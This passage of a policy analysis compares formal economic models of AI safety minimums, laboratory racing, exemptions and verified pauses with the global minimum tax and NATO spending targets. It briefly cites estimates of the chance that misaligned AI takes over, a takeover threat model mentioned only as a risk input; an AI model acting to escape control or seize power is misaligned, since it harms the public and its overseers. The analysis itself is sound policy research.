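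With an even split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and lower floors in that range reduce it more. A floor of 0.38 would reduce it by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting safety to that level. A floor above 0.50 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists for every split that gives both companies a share. In their worked example, the companies also renegotiate the split after the regulator announces a floor of 0.49. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety again falls to 0.49.

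The next table applies the paper's formulas to several combinations of floors, with the revenue always split evenly.

| Floor for the developer | Floor for the finished product | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
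| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When both the developer and the specialist must meet safety minimums, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. Each company would like the other to invest more, but without a rule neither can rely on the other's promise to do so. Once the developer has made its promised investment, the specialist earns most by adding only its usual 0.25. A rule that binds both makes their promises credible, which gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

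A strict floor on the finished product alone also achieves a safety level of 1, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any additional cost would drive the specialist out.

The dangerous combination is therefore a weak rule for those who apply AI and an exemption for those who build it. A government could end up with this by regulating uses, such as medical or legal tools, but not the underlying model. Most of the frontier laws now in force instead put the main duties on the developer, as the AI Act and California's SB 53 do, and the European Commission's guidelines exempt most companies that modify a model. That resembles the fourth row, where safety rises, but less than it would if the rule covered both groups.

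Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a larger game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Floors backfired in this game too when they were set just below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the specialist. In an example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered total safety.

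### When a floor changes nothing

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more reassuring result. In its model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, each firm decides how much safety training to add, and the firms compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, such as a chatbot that gives a traveller wrong legal advice about a cancellation. Each additional round of training prevents fewer accidents than the last.

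Each firm weighs the cost of training against the cost of accidents, which gives it a target level of safety. It tops up whatever the provider has supplied until it reaches that target. Suppose the target is 10 units and the provider supplies 4, so each firm adds 6. The effect of a floor then depends on where it applies and how high it is:

| Floor | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total safety |
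|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 for the finished product | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 for the finished product | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 7 for the provider | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12 for the provider | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A floor of 7 for the provider nearly doubles its safety work but makes no product safer, because the firms cut their own work by the same amount. An inspector who looked only at the provider would record a large improvement. The floor can still be worthwhile, since one round of training by the provider benefits every firm. Tsoy finds that the provider may do too little of this training because its fees capture only part of the benefit. In that case, a moderate floor can raise the industry's combined profit even when total safety stays the same.

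If a safety minimum is so strict that complying costs firms more than the AI model saves them, they will stop using the model. A provider may also leave the market if its own minimum is too high. Tsoy does not estimate how strict either minimum would have to be to have these effects on any real company.

In this model, a floor never lowers safety, whatever its level. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is how downstream companies respond to a less safe AI model. Without a floor, Laufer's specialist adds 0.25 to safety regardless of what it receives, so a developer that does less safety work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A floor removes this penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms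 make up the shortfall even without a floor, so a low floor gives the provider no new reason to do less. Which formal model is closer to reality depends on whether companies that build on a less safe AI model do more safety work of their own. Researchers could investigate this by comparing products built on different AI models.

Neither model suits catastrophic risk, which Tsoy explicitly excludes. In Tsoy's model, firms choose a sensible target because accidents cost them money, but a firm would bear only a tiny part of the cost of a pandemic that its product helped to start. In Laufer's model, companies invest in safety because customers pay for it, and customers pay little to protect strangers. The unregulated level of safety against catastrophic risks is probably low, so even a modest minimum could exceed it.

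### A race for a prize

Gan's paper on racing deals directly with catastrophe. In its model, three equal laboratories each give 5% of their computing power to safety research, choose a fixed share for capability research and use the rest to serve customers. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. If the laboratories put 50% of their computing power into capability research, the race lasts 18 months.

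The first advantage of speed is a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The contest is not winner-takes-all. A one-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by about 2.5. A laboratory wins 55% of the time if it is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, and 33% of the time if all three are level.

In Gan's main case, faster development is more dangerous. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at that level, which adds some danger, but less than the extra knowledge removes.

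Each laboratory has to decide when to stop slowing down. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the whole industry's hazard, meaning the danger added up over the race. Finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% of a laboratory's expected payoff: 0.25% because money now is worth more than money later, and 2.5% because of the better odds of winning. But because a catastrophe would ruin all three, the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if V is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The general condition is

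V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much a head start improves the odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5).

If the laboratories set a common limit on research to maximise their joint profit, the condition would be much simpler, V ≥ r. One of them wins the prize at any speed, so the group benefits from haste only by receiving the prize sooner, and together the laboratories bear the whole hazard. The group would therefore accept a month of delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%, while a racing laboratory would require a reduction 33 times as large.

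| Case | Research share | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common limit with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is almost a complete halt, and few governments would accept one for more than five years. The case with a maximum delay is easier to imagine, but the common limit then removes well under half of the risk.

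### More safety work, faster racing

A spending floor like those Bengio, Hinton and the AI Futures Project proposed would raise the safety share but would not necessarily limit speed. Gan tests this by imposing higher safety shares on all three laboratories and letting them choose their research shares again.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common limit on research |
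|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories also show offsetting behaviour, raising their research share from 50% to 75% because more safety knowledge makes each month of haste less dangerous. Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had stayed at 50%, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the potential improvement. The floor is still worth having in this model, but a regulator who assumed that laboratories would not react would overestimate its benefit.

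Gan's model probably overstates the offset, at least through this channel. If laboratories spend 25% of their computing power on safety and 75% on research, they have none left for customers. They can do this in the model only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoff during the race. A real company needs that revenue to pay for its chips, unless investors will cover the loss. The AI Futures Project's proposed floor for customers would also prevent this by limiting research directly.

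Gan's companion paper on allocation removes the race. A regulator controls a single laboratory and diverts computing from customers to extra safety work, leaving capability research on schedule. Gan finds that this lowers risk from 75% to 51%. The plan does more of the extra safety work early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. A floor that requires the same percentage every year lacks this advantage. The amount of safety computing differs between the two papers, so the similar risk figures (51% and 53.6%) do not mean that racing makes little difference.

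Gan applies the racing results to the White House Accord, whose audits cover safety controls but do not limit speed. In the model, the Accord would not slow the race, because every company would gain as much from speeding up as before. The audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but even a fivefold increase at all three companies would leave the risk at 53.6%. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change this.

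That conclusion does not cover every testing rule. Gan does not model tests or make any claim about how well audits work. A test that can stop a company from training or using an AI model restricts speed as well as requiring safety work, so its effect would fall between that of a higher safety share and that of a common limit. The Accord does not give auditors the power to stop training or use.

### What this means for an exempt laboratory

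Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three laboratories restrains itself. If it slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a common limit would achieve. The proportion is only slightly higher for milder restraint. A single laboratory that cuts research to 10% achieves 30% of the improvement that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

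An exemption would probably not remove all of the other 73%, because it would usually free only one of the three laboratories, whereas two are free in Gan's case. The model has no exemption clause, but it calculates industry hazard as an average over the three laboratories, which allows a rough estimate. If two laboratories moved to the coordinated pace and the exempt one kept its research share at 50%, the risk would be about 40%, and about half of the common limit's benefit would remain. The exempt laboratory might also slow down, since it would be more than four years ahead and have little to gain from a longer lead.

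The greater difficulty is that the other two would probably not accept the deal, because by Gan's formula each would have about a 2% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three moved together. An agreement that exempts one leading developer could therefore lose its other members as well. A voluntary pledge would not hold in the model either, because at the coordinated pace each laboratory could improve its chances by speeding up.

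These estimates concern a limit on research, and they assume that the exempt laboratory is as large and advanced as the others. They are a poor guide to the effect of exempting a start-up with a hundredth of the computing power. But an exemption that helped a start-up become a fourth equal competitor could increase the danger. In the model, two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk, while four put in 95% and face an 81% risk. This weakens the argument that exemptions for small developers are harmless because they preserve competition, though competition has benefits that Gan does not measure.

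### How much weight the 75% can bear

The 75% is an input to the model. Gan takes it from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which reflects that group's judgement, and adjusts the hazard to match. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has given the same figure for a transition with almost no safety effort. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, but those answers don't assume a full-speed race, so they would be expected to be lower.

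Gan therefore repeats the main comparison using 25%, which is the group Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Risk under a common limit | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hazard reduction for which a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same, as a multiple of the common limit's condition | 33 | 6.9 |

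Racing is still much more dangerous than coordination, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The results for higher safety shares come only from the 75% case, so the drop to 53.6% is not a forecast of what a 25% floor would achieve.

Gan chooses the value of a head start, rather than measuring it, so that racing laboratories pick a research share of 50%, the share he has assumed. The model can therefore show how strong the incentive to race must be if laboratories race, but not whether they do. When the risk of a full-speed race is below about 11.8%, no value fits, because impatience and the shared hazard already push laboratories past 50% without any prize, so someone who puts that risk at 10% cannot use these numbers.

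The paper is also a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it. His companion papers use the same underlying model of AI progress, so agreement among the papers is not independent confirmation.

### Hidden progress

All of this assumes that rivals can see how fast each laboratory is moving. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops that assumption. In its two-firm race, danger arises only when the leading AI model gets ahead of safety. Both firms race if the danger is low, and both hold back out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A common minimum might help most in this middle range by giving each firm reason to expect the other to hold back, although the paper's model does not include a regulator.

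The firms' restraint depends on their ability to respond to each other. The paper therefore adds a delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival doesn't know about the capability. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder restraint is to sustain. A safety duty that begins only at public release leaves this delay in place. If the duty also covered internal models, rivals and regulators would learn about progress earlier, which could help sustain restraint even if the tests found nothing.

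The two-firm model also differs from Gan's on the effect of better safety research. In Gan's model, it encourages laboratories to race faster, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. The two firms can advance in step with safety at no risk, so faster safety research lets their profits grow faster without danger. Gan's laboratories have no risk-free path, and safety knowledge only makes a given speed less dangerous. Whether a spending floor leads to offsetting behaviour therefore depends partly on whether safety research can make some level of capability fully safe or only reduce its risk.

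### When one country is outside the rule

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the racing model to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower learns from the leader's discoveries as well as its own, but it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If the leader pauses alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so the leader has some room to act without an agreement, but not much.

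A safety rule in the leading country can increase the world's total risk. In the model, a monthly limit on risk does this, and so does a waiting period before a company uses its newest models for research. Both reduce the danger from the leader's own laboratories, but they cause most of their delay late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers spread the delay more evenly. A government that acts before others join should therefore consider when a rule slows its companies as well as how much.

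If both countries pause, each must be able to detect a secret advance and respond in time. This gets harder because the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost one of the countries more than the agreement is worth to it.

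The agreement's time limit rises to 25.5 months if both countries also carry out and verify matching safety research, because cooperation is then worth more to each of them. A verified safety minimum could therefore support a pause as well as reduce risk directly. Halving the cost of monitoring raises the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

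An exemption for military computing would probably make monitoring more expensive, since inspectors would have to rule out secret training in places they could not enter. The model does not include such an exemption. It also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk that inspections would reveal military secrets, which may be the main reason a government would want the exemption.

### Where the assumptions differ

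| Model | Effect of a minimum | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Can lower safety if it is weak and covers only the specialist; raises safety and both profits if it covers both companies well | Without a rule, the specialist does not make up for a less safe starting model |
| Tsoy | None below the level that firms would choose anyway; higher safety above it, until companies leave | Firms pay for the accidents they cause |
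| Gan, on racing | Lower risk, partly offset by faster research | A head start improves the odds of a prize, and revenue from customers doesn't count |

Laufer et al. and Tsoy treat safety as a quality of the finished product, so their floors are closer to outcome floors, while Gan's is a spending floor. Their results can all be true at once. A company might pass safety work down to its customers, as Laufer et al.'s developer does, and also speed up its research because safety work makes moving fast less dangerous.

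All three models assume full compliance. Laufer and colleagues assume penalties that nobody would risk, Tsoy assumes perfect audits, and Gan sets the safety share directly. In these models, no company can relabel its existing work or leave part of its budget out of the calculation, so the nominal floor and the effective floor are the same. Gan's figures suggest that if the three laboratories met a 25% requirement with 10 points of real safety research and 15 points of relabelled capability work, the risk would be 67.5% instead of 53.6%. That increase of about 14 percentage points is nearly twice the increase caused by faster racing when the safety research is real.

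## The global minimum tax

Unlike the floors in the formal models, the global minimum tax on large companies is a real policy, with exceptions that governments negotiated. It is the closest existing case of states agreeing on a numerical minimum to stop a race to the bottom, here a race to attract companies by cutting their taxes.

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on the tax in a forum of the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Under the agreement, multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), no country has to adopt the rules, but each has agreed to accept that others may apply them.

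### How the top-up tax works

A group calculates its tax rate in each country by dividing the tax on its profits there by those profits. If the rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax. ICLE's *The Tax Cartel*, a hostile account from an American research centre, describes the order in which countries may collect it. The country where the group earned the profit has first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. If that country does not collect, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule, often by refusing the group tax deductions.

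A tax haven therefore cannot protect a company by staying out of the agreement, as long as some other country with a claim to the top-up tax applies the rules. The company pays the tax either way, and the haven can only choose whether to collect it or let another government do so.

A carve-out exempts some of a company's profit from the top-up, based on its payroll and tangible assets, such as factories and machines. The exempt amount started at 10% of payroll plus 8% of assets and will fall to 5% of each by 2033. The carve-out is meant to spare an ordinary return on real activity, so that the top-up falls on profits that companies move on paper, for instance by assigning a patent to a subsidiary in a tax haven.

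Suppose a company earns 100 in a country and pays 9 in tax there, so its rate is six points below the 15% minimum. Its allowance exempts 40 of the profit, so the top-up is 6% of the remaining 60, or 3.6, and the company pays 12.6% in total. If the country charged no tax, the top-up would be 15% of 60, and the company would pay only 9%. In the effective-floor formula, the rule covers 60% of this company's profit.

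Credits can lower the payment further. Suppose another company with no allowance earns 100, owes 15 in tax and receives a research credit of 5 from the state. If the credit counts as a tax cut, the company's rate is 10% and it owes a top-up of 5, which cancels the benefit. But a qualified refundable credit counts as income. The tax stays at 15 while income rises to 105, so the rate is 15/105, or about 14.3%, and the company owes a top-up of only 0.75.

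| Case | Income counted | Tax counted | Rate | Top-up | Company pays, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax, with a carve-out of 40 | 100 | 9 | 9% | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Credit of 5 counts as a tax cut | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5 | 15 |
| Credit of 5 counts as income | 105 | 15 | 14.3% | 0.75 | 10.75 |

The company in the last row keeps 85% of its credit. The rules treat a qualified refundable credit differently because the state must pay it in cash within four years, even to a company that owes no tax. The credit therefore works much like a grant, and grants count as income. If the rules treated it as a tax cut, governments could simply send grants instead.

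Critics of the minimum tax think this rewards the wrong kind of competition. Michel's *OECD Rules Risk Fueling Competition for State Subsidies* says a tax cut lowers a company's measured rate about five times as much as an equal subsidy. That ratio fits the American federal rate of 21%, at which a credit of 5 on a profit of 100 lowers the measured rate to 16% if counted as a tax cut, but only to 20% if counted as income. Michel argues that low rates at least treat all companies alike, while subsidies favour those with political connections.

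### What the exceptions cost

Researchers began estimating the cost of the carve-out before the rules were final. In July 2021 the EU Tax Observatory (2021), a research centre, simulated the tax using the reports that multinationals file on their profits in each country. In the simulation, a 15% minimum without a carve-out raised €48 billion a year for the European Union. A 5% carve-out reduced this by 15%, to about €41 billion, and a 7.5% carve-out by 23%.

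By October, with newer data, the EU Tax Observatory's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Tax* (2021) put the EU's revenue without carve-outs at more than €80 billion. The estimate had grown by two-thirds in three months, a much larger change than the carve-out makes, so the percentages are safer to use than the amounts. Worldwide, similar calculations give about €179 billion a year without carve-outs and €139 billion to €165 billion with them, a loss of 8% to 22%, assuming that neither companies nor governments change their behaviour.

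The minimum tax's allowance grows with payroll and equipment, so a company can reduce its top-up tax by moving real production to a low-tax country. The EU Tax Observatory has warned that this also encourages tax havens to keep their rates low, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists.

A later estimate is much more pessimistic. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsaeter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) considered all the loopholes together and found that the tax as it then stood would raise less than 5% of global corporate tax revenue, compared with 9% at the same rate without loopholes, according to Commercial Risk's *Global multinational minimum tax weakened by loopholes*. In the report, the economist Joseph Stiglitz called the minimum "largely toothless" (cited in World Economic Forum, 2023). OECD economists put the gain higher, at 6.5% to 8.1% of corporate tax revenue,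 but their figure includes extra tax on profits that companies would stop shifting.

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, disputes that the carve-out is a loophole. It says the carve-out had been part of the debate from the start and that the report misunderstood its purpose. This is a fair point about the negotiators' intentions, but it does not change the tax owed by a company that pays 9%.

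The cost of non-participation is harder to isolate. The October 2021 simulation assigned about €57 billion a year to the United States, which never adopted the rules. That figure gives a rough idea of the scale, though governments still collect some of the money through domestic top-up taxes elsewhere or through America's own minimum tax.

All these figures are simulations. Evidence from the returns has only begun to accumulate, because groups were working towards a filing deadline of 30 June 2026, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

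### Who joined, and what they did next

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, July 2026) was the first systematic comparison of how countries had responded to the tax, with adoption data for 218 tax systems.

| Group | Number | Domestic top-up tax | Collection by parent's country | Undertaxed profits rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with data | 218 | 62 | 47 | 33 |
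| Tax havens | 22 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Company tax below 15% in 2021 | 33 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| No company tax in 2021 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

More than 70% of the 218, including China, India and the United States, had adopted none of the three rules. This overstates the gap in one respect, because high-tax countries have few low-taxed profits to top up. Adoption by tax havens is a better measure of success. Most havens now have a domestic top-up tax, which would have been hard to imagine ten years ago, but the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands do not.

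Pressure from other countries seems to influence whether a country adopts a domestic top-up tax. Among 104 countries, Koch and colleagues found that a country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have one when 10% more of its ten largest investors had adopted the parent-country rule. This is a correlation, but it fits what we would expect if havens adopt the tax to stop other governments from collecting it.

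The long fall in headline tax rates has also stopped. The average in OECD countries fell from 24.7% in 2015 to 23.3% in 2021, then rose to 24.2% in 2025. Koch and colleagues caution that governments also needed money after the pandemic. Several low-tax countries did not change their rates. Ireland still charges 12.5%, Bulgaria 10% and Hungary 9%, and each collects a top-up from large groups only. Smaller companies still pay the low rate, as do large ones on profits within the allowance.

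Governments have shifted some of their competition to tax credits. Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits so that they count as income. Singapore's government said in its 2026 budget that it would keep using incentives to attract investment and adapt them to the rules.

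Bermuda made the clearest switch from low tax rates to tax credits. It had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced one at 15% for groups above the €750 million threshold. It then passed a law creating several tax credits, including one for multinational insurers based on their staff and spending. Judged by its tax rate alone, Bermuda would no longer look like a tax haven. The study does not measure how much of the new tax the credits return.

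The OECD's members saw this risk and plan to monitor "related benefits", meaning payments meant to compensate companies for the minimum tax, and to stop them from counting favourably. But a credit for hiring insurance staff may be both a genuine incentive and a refund of the tax. An official classifying it faces much the same difficulty as one separating safety research from capability research.

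### How the United States won an exemption

The United States helped broker the 2021 agreement under President Biden, but Congress never adopted it. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that it had "no force or effect" in the country. His administration objected most to the undertaxed profits rule, because it would let foreign governments collect tax on American companies' profits, even those earned in the United States, without American consent.

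In May 2025 Congress also threatened countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including those with an undertaxed profits rule. A proposed section 899 of the tax code would have imposed extra taxes on certain payments to people and companies from these countries, as Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* explains. In June the G7 countries agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the proposal.

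The wider forum took another six months to agree, reaching a deal on 5 January 2026. Some members feared that the concession would put their own companies at a disadvantage, and A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* reports that some EU states were still objecting in December 2025.

The exemption is an equivalence clause. A group whose parent company is in a country with an approved tax system owes nothing under the parent-country rule or the undertaxed profits rule. To qualify, a country needs a headline rate of at least 20%, a domestic minimum of at least 15% and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits. There must also be no "material risk" that its companies pay less than 15% overall, either at home or abroad. Only the United States has qualified so far. Other countries can apply in 2027 or 2028, and the forum will review the whole system's effects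 by 2029.

American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them, so the exemption is only partial. In countries without them, an American group faces only the United States' own minimum tax on foreign profits, which has a rate of 14% and applies to the average across all those profits. For example, a group that earns 100 in a country with no company tax and 100 in a country that charges 28% has an average rate of 14%, so it owes roughly nothing more to the United States. A group from a country that applies the ordinary rules would owe up to 15 on the first 100. The OECD's test does not detect this because it measures a country's companies together and over time.

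The package also loosened the rules for everyone. Some non-refundable credits and other tax breaks no longer lower a company's measured rate if they depend on spending or physical production. The limit is 5.5% of payroll or depreciation, whichever is larger, though the company can instead use 1% of the value of its tangible assets.

An OECD example shows how much the new rules can reduce the top-up tax. Scaled down, a company earns 100 before credits and owes 15 in tax. It receives a refundable credit of 10 and a non-refundable credit of 5, so it pays no tax on balance. Under the old rules, its rate was 10/110, or 9.1%, and the ordinary formula gives a top-up of 6.5 before any carve-out. Under the new rules, with a limit of 11, the company can add the 5 back to its tax and remove 6 of the refundable credit from its income. Its rate rises to 15/104, or 14.4%, and the top-up falls to 0.6.

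Pascal Saint-Amans, who ran the OECD's tax centre when countries negotiated the original agreement, sees this as a retreat from that agreement's purpose. He writes in Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) that the provision will largely benefit the United States, which has traditionally relied on non-refundable credits. Poorer countries may lose, because companies can again press them for tax breaks that the minimum had made pointless.

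Nobody published an assessment of the amendments' effects beforehand. In *How the global minimum tax amendments could reshape Europe’s tax incentives*, Dom (2026) used 2022 data to estimate how much room for tax breaks the limits would create in each EU country. Luxembourg ranked near the top relative to the size of its economy, although it is not widely known as a manufacturing centre. Dom warns that the data probably overstate eligible assets, and that many EU countries tax companies well above 15% anyway.

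Governments have mostly accepted the package. The European Commission confirmed that the package applies under the existing EU directive, which refers to exceptions agreed at the OECD, so member states did not have to vote on an amendment. Britain has signalled it will adopt parts of the package, according to Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*, and the Government of Liechtenstein has proposed changes to its law. Koch and colleagues cite a report that Brazil has asked for its own exemption.

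### Whether the exemption saved the agreement

Jeff Goldstein, a former Biden administration official, defends the compromise by arguing that American retaliation could have destroyed the whole project and put countries "back at square one". Goldstein (2026), in *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on for a global minimum corporate*, adds that governments are gaining experience with the tax and can adjust it more easily than they could start again. Saint-Amans, despite his criticism, agrees that the minimum tax might have unravelled without a deal.

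The reply is that the United States did less in return for its exemption than Developer C, which at least did some new safety work in the earlier example of a spending floor. The United States withdrew a threat and promised to let its companies credit foreign top-up taxes against their American tax bill, but it did not adopt the common rules. The undertaxed profits rule was meant to reach companies whose home country stayed out of those rules, and the largest such country is now exempt from it.

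Saint-Amans thinks Europe could have resisted, because the EU could have said it lacked the unanimity it needs to change its tax rules, and because its market is large enough for the undertaxed profits rule to work. He attributes the outcome to fear of retaliation. Yet an article republished in Tax Journal's *The implications of G7 agreement on the global minimum tax* soon after the G7 compromise held that the EU had "little choice" but to work with it for now. Both views depend on whether Congress would have enacted section 899, which nobody can know because Europe never tested the threat.

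Goldstein's hope that governments will tighten the tax later has little support so far. Governments made the carve-out more generous during 2021, then in 2026 added the American exemption and the new room for tax breaks. They could reverse some of this after the review due by 2029, which will check whether companies are moving their headquarters to exempt countries and whether profits are collecting in havens without a domestic top-up tax. Havens with mostly American companies now have the most reason not to have such a tax. They cannot waive it only for American groups, because a domestic top-up tax must treat all groups alike to keep its approved status.

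Some economists would not mind if the tax failed. ICLE points out that average company tax rates in OECD countries fell from about 47% in 1980 to 23% in 2023 while company tax revenue held steady or rose, and concludes that there was no race to the bottom. If that is right, exemptions from the minimum tax do little harm. The argument does not apply to AI testing, because the damage from too low a standard would not show up in tax receipts.

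### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful feature of the tax to copy is its order of collection. The developer's home country could have the first right to test an AI model, and countries where the developer sells it could test it if the home country did not. Staying out would then help a state's companies less, and the state might prefer to build its own competent testing body. This arrangement would be gentler than the trade bans that Trager and colleagues proposed, because a model could still enter the market once one of these countries had tested it.

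A spending floor could use the mechanism almost unchanged. If the floor were 20% and a developer spent 12% on safety, any participating country where it operated could charge it the missing 8% and give the money to independent researchers. This would remove the advantage of spending less, but it would not make the developer's staff more careful.

Another country can make up for missing tax more easily than for missing safety tests. A tax office can collect 3.6 from a local subsidiary without the parent company's help. A foreign tester needs access to the model, which the developer or its government can refuse, as in the American request to keep new models from Britain's testers. A government also loses little if its tax arrives two years late with interest, whereas a late test leaves the public exposed in the meantime.

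Tax is also measured in money, and companies already prepare audited accounts in it. Even so, the minimum tax needed hundreds of pages of rules, and a survey published by the Tax Foundation estimated the cost of compliance at about €1.2 billion to set up and €517 million a year to run. Without a common unit or audited accounts for safety, a regulator could not calculate that a developer's tests were six points short of a minimum.

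The problem with tax credits applies less directly to safety testing, because refunding a tax defeats its purpose, while a test whose cost is refunded has still taken place. A refund could even help small developers, much as the proposed American tax credit for safety research would help those that expand such work. States that wanted to attract AI companies would be more likely to compete through lenient inspectors, weak liability laws or a loose definition of what counts as a test, all of which other countries would find harder to see than a credit in a published budget.

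The American exemption is probably the most relevant part of the tax agreement for AI testing, because the United States is home to most of the leading AI developers and has shown that it can make other governments back down. It could ask them to accept its own testing regime as equivalent, which might be reasonable if the tests were good. But governments approved the American tax system based on its overall results. An equivalence clause for testing would have to apply to each model, because safe models cannot offset a dangerous one the way one company's higher tax payments can offset another's shortfall.

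## Spending targets for defence and foreign aid

Officials enforcing the global minimum tax can start from companies' audited accounts. For defence and foreign aid, governments set a minimum for their own spending and report the totals themselves, under a definition they agreed together. Both targets are old enough to show how governments use this freedom to define and report their own spending.

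### NATO's 2% guideline

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's members agreed to move towards spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence within a decade. According to NATO (2026), defence ministers had adopted the 2% guideline in 2006. Members also agreed in 2014 that at least 20% of defence spending should go on major equipment and the research behind it. They faced no penalty for missing either figure.

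Tables that NATO (2025) published in June 2025 give the following count of members at 2% or more. The 2024 figure is an estimate.

| 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 18 |

Some of the movement in these ratios has little to do with defence policy. France's ratio rose from 1.82% in 2019 to 1.99% in 2020, although its real spending grew by only 1%, because the pandemic had shrunk its economy. In 2021 the ratio fell even though France spent more. Bulgaria's ratio reached 3.14% in 2019, when it paid for American fighter jets in advance, and fell back to 1.59% a year later.

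NATO's annual report for 2025 stated that every member had reported spending at least 2% of GDP on defence. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives revised figures that put Czechia (1.86%), Slovenia (1.57%) and Albania (1.48%) below that level. The other 28 members with armed forces reached 2%, 12 of them only just.

### What counts towards the 5% target

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, under pressure from President Trump, NATO members set a new spending target of 5% of GDP by 2035. They agreed to "allocate at least 3.5%" to core defence but "account for up to 1.5%" for related purposes (NATO, 2025). A government can account for money it was already spending, so the second part need not lead to any new spending.

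The core part uses NATO's older definition, which is fairly strict. It covers payments by a national government for its own armed forces, those of its allies or the alliance as a whole. Military pensions count, as does research that never leads to a weapon, but civil defence does not. Police and coastguards count only in proportion to the units that have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad. For a partly civilian project, such as an airfield, a government may include the military component only if it can account for it separately or estimate it.

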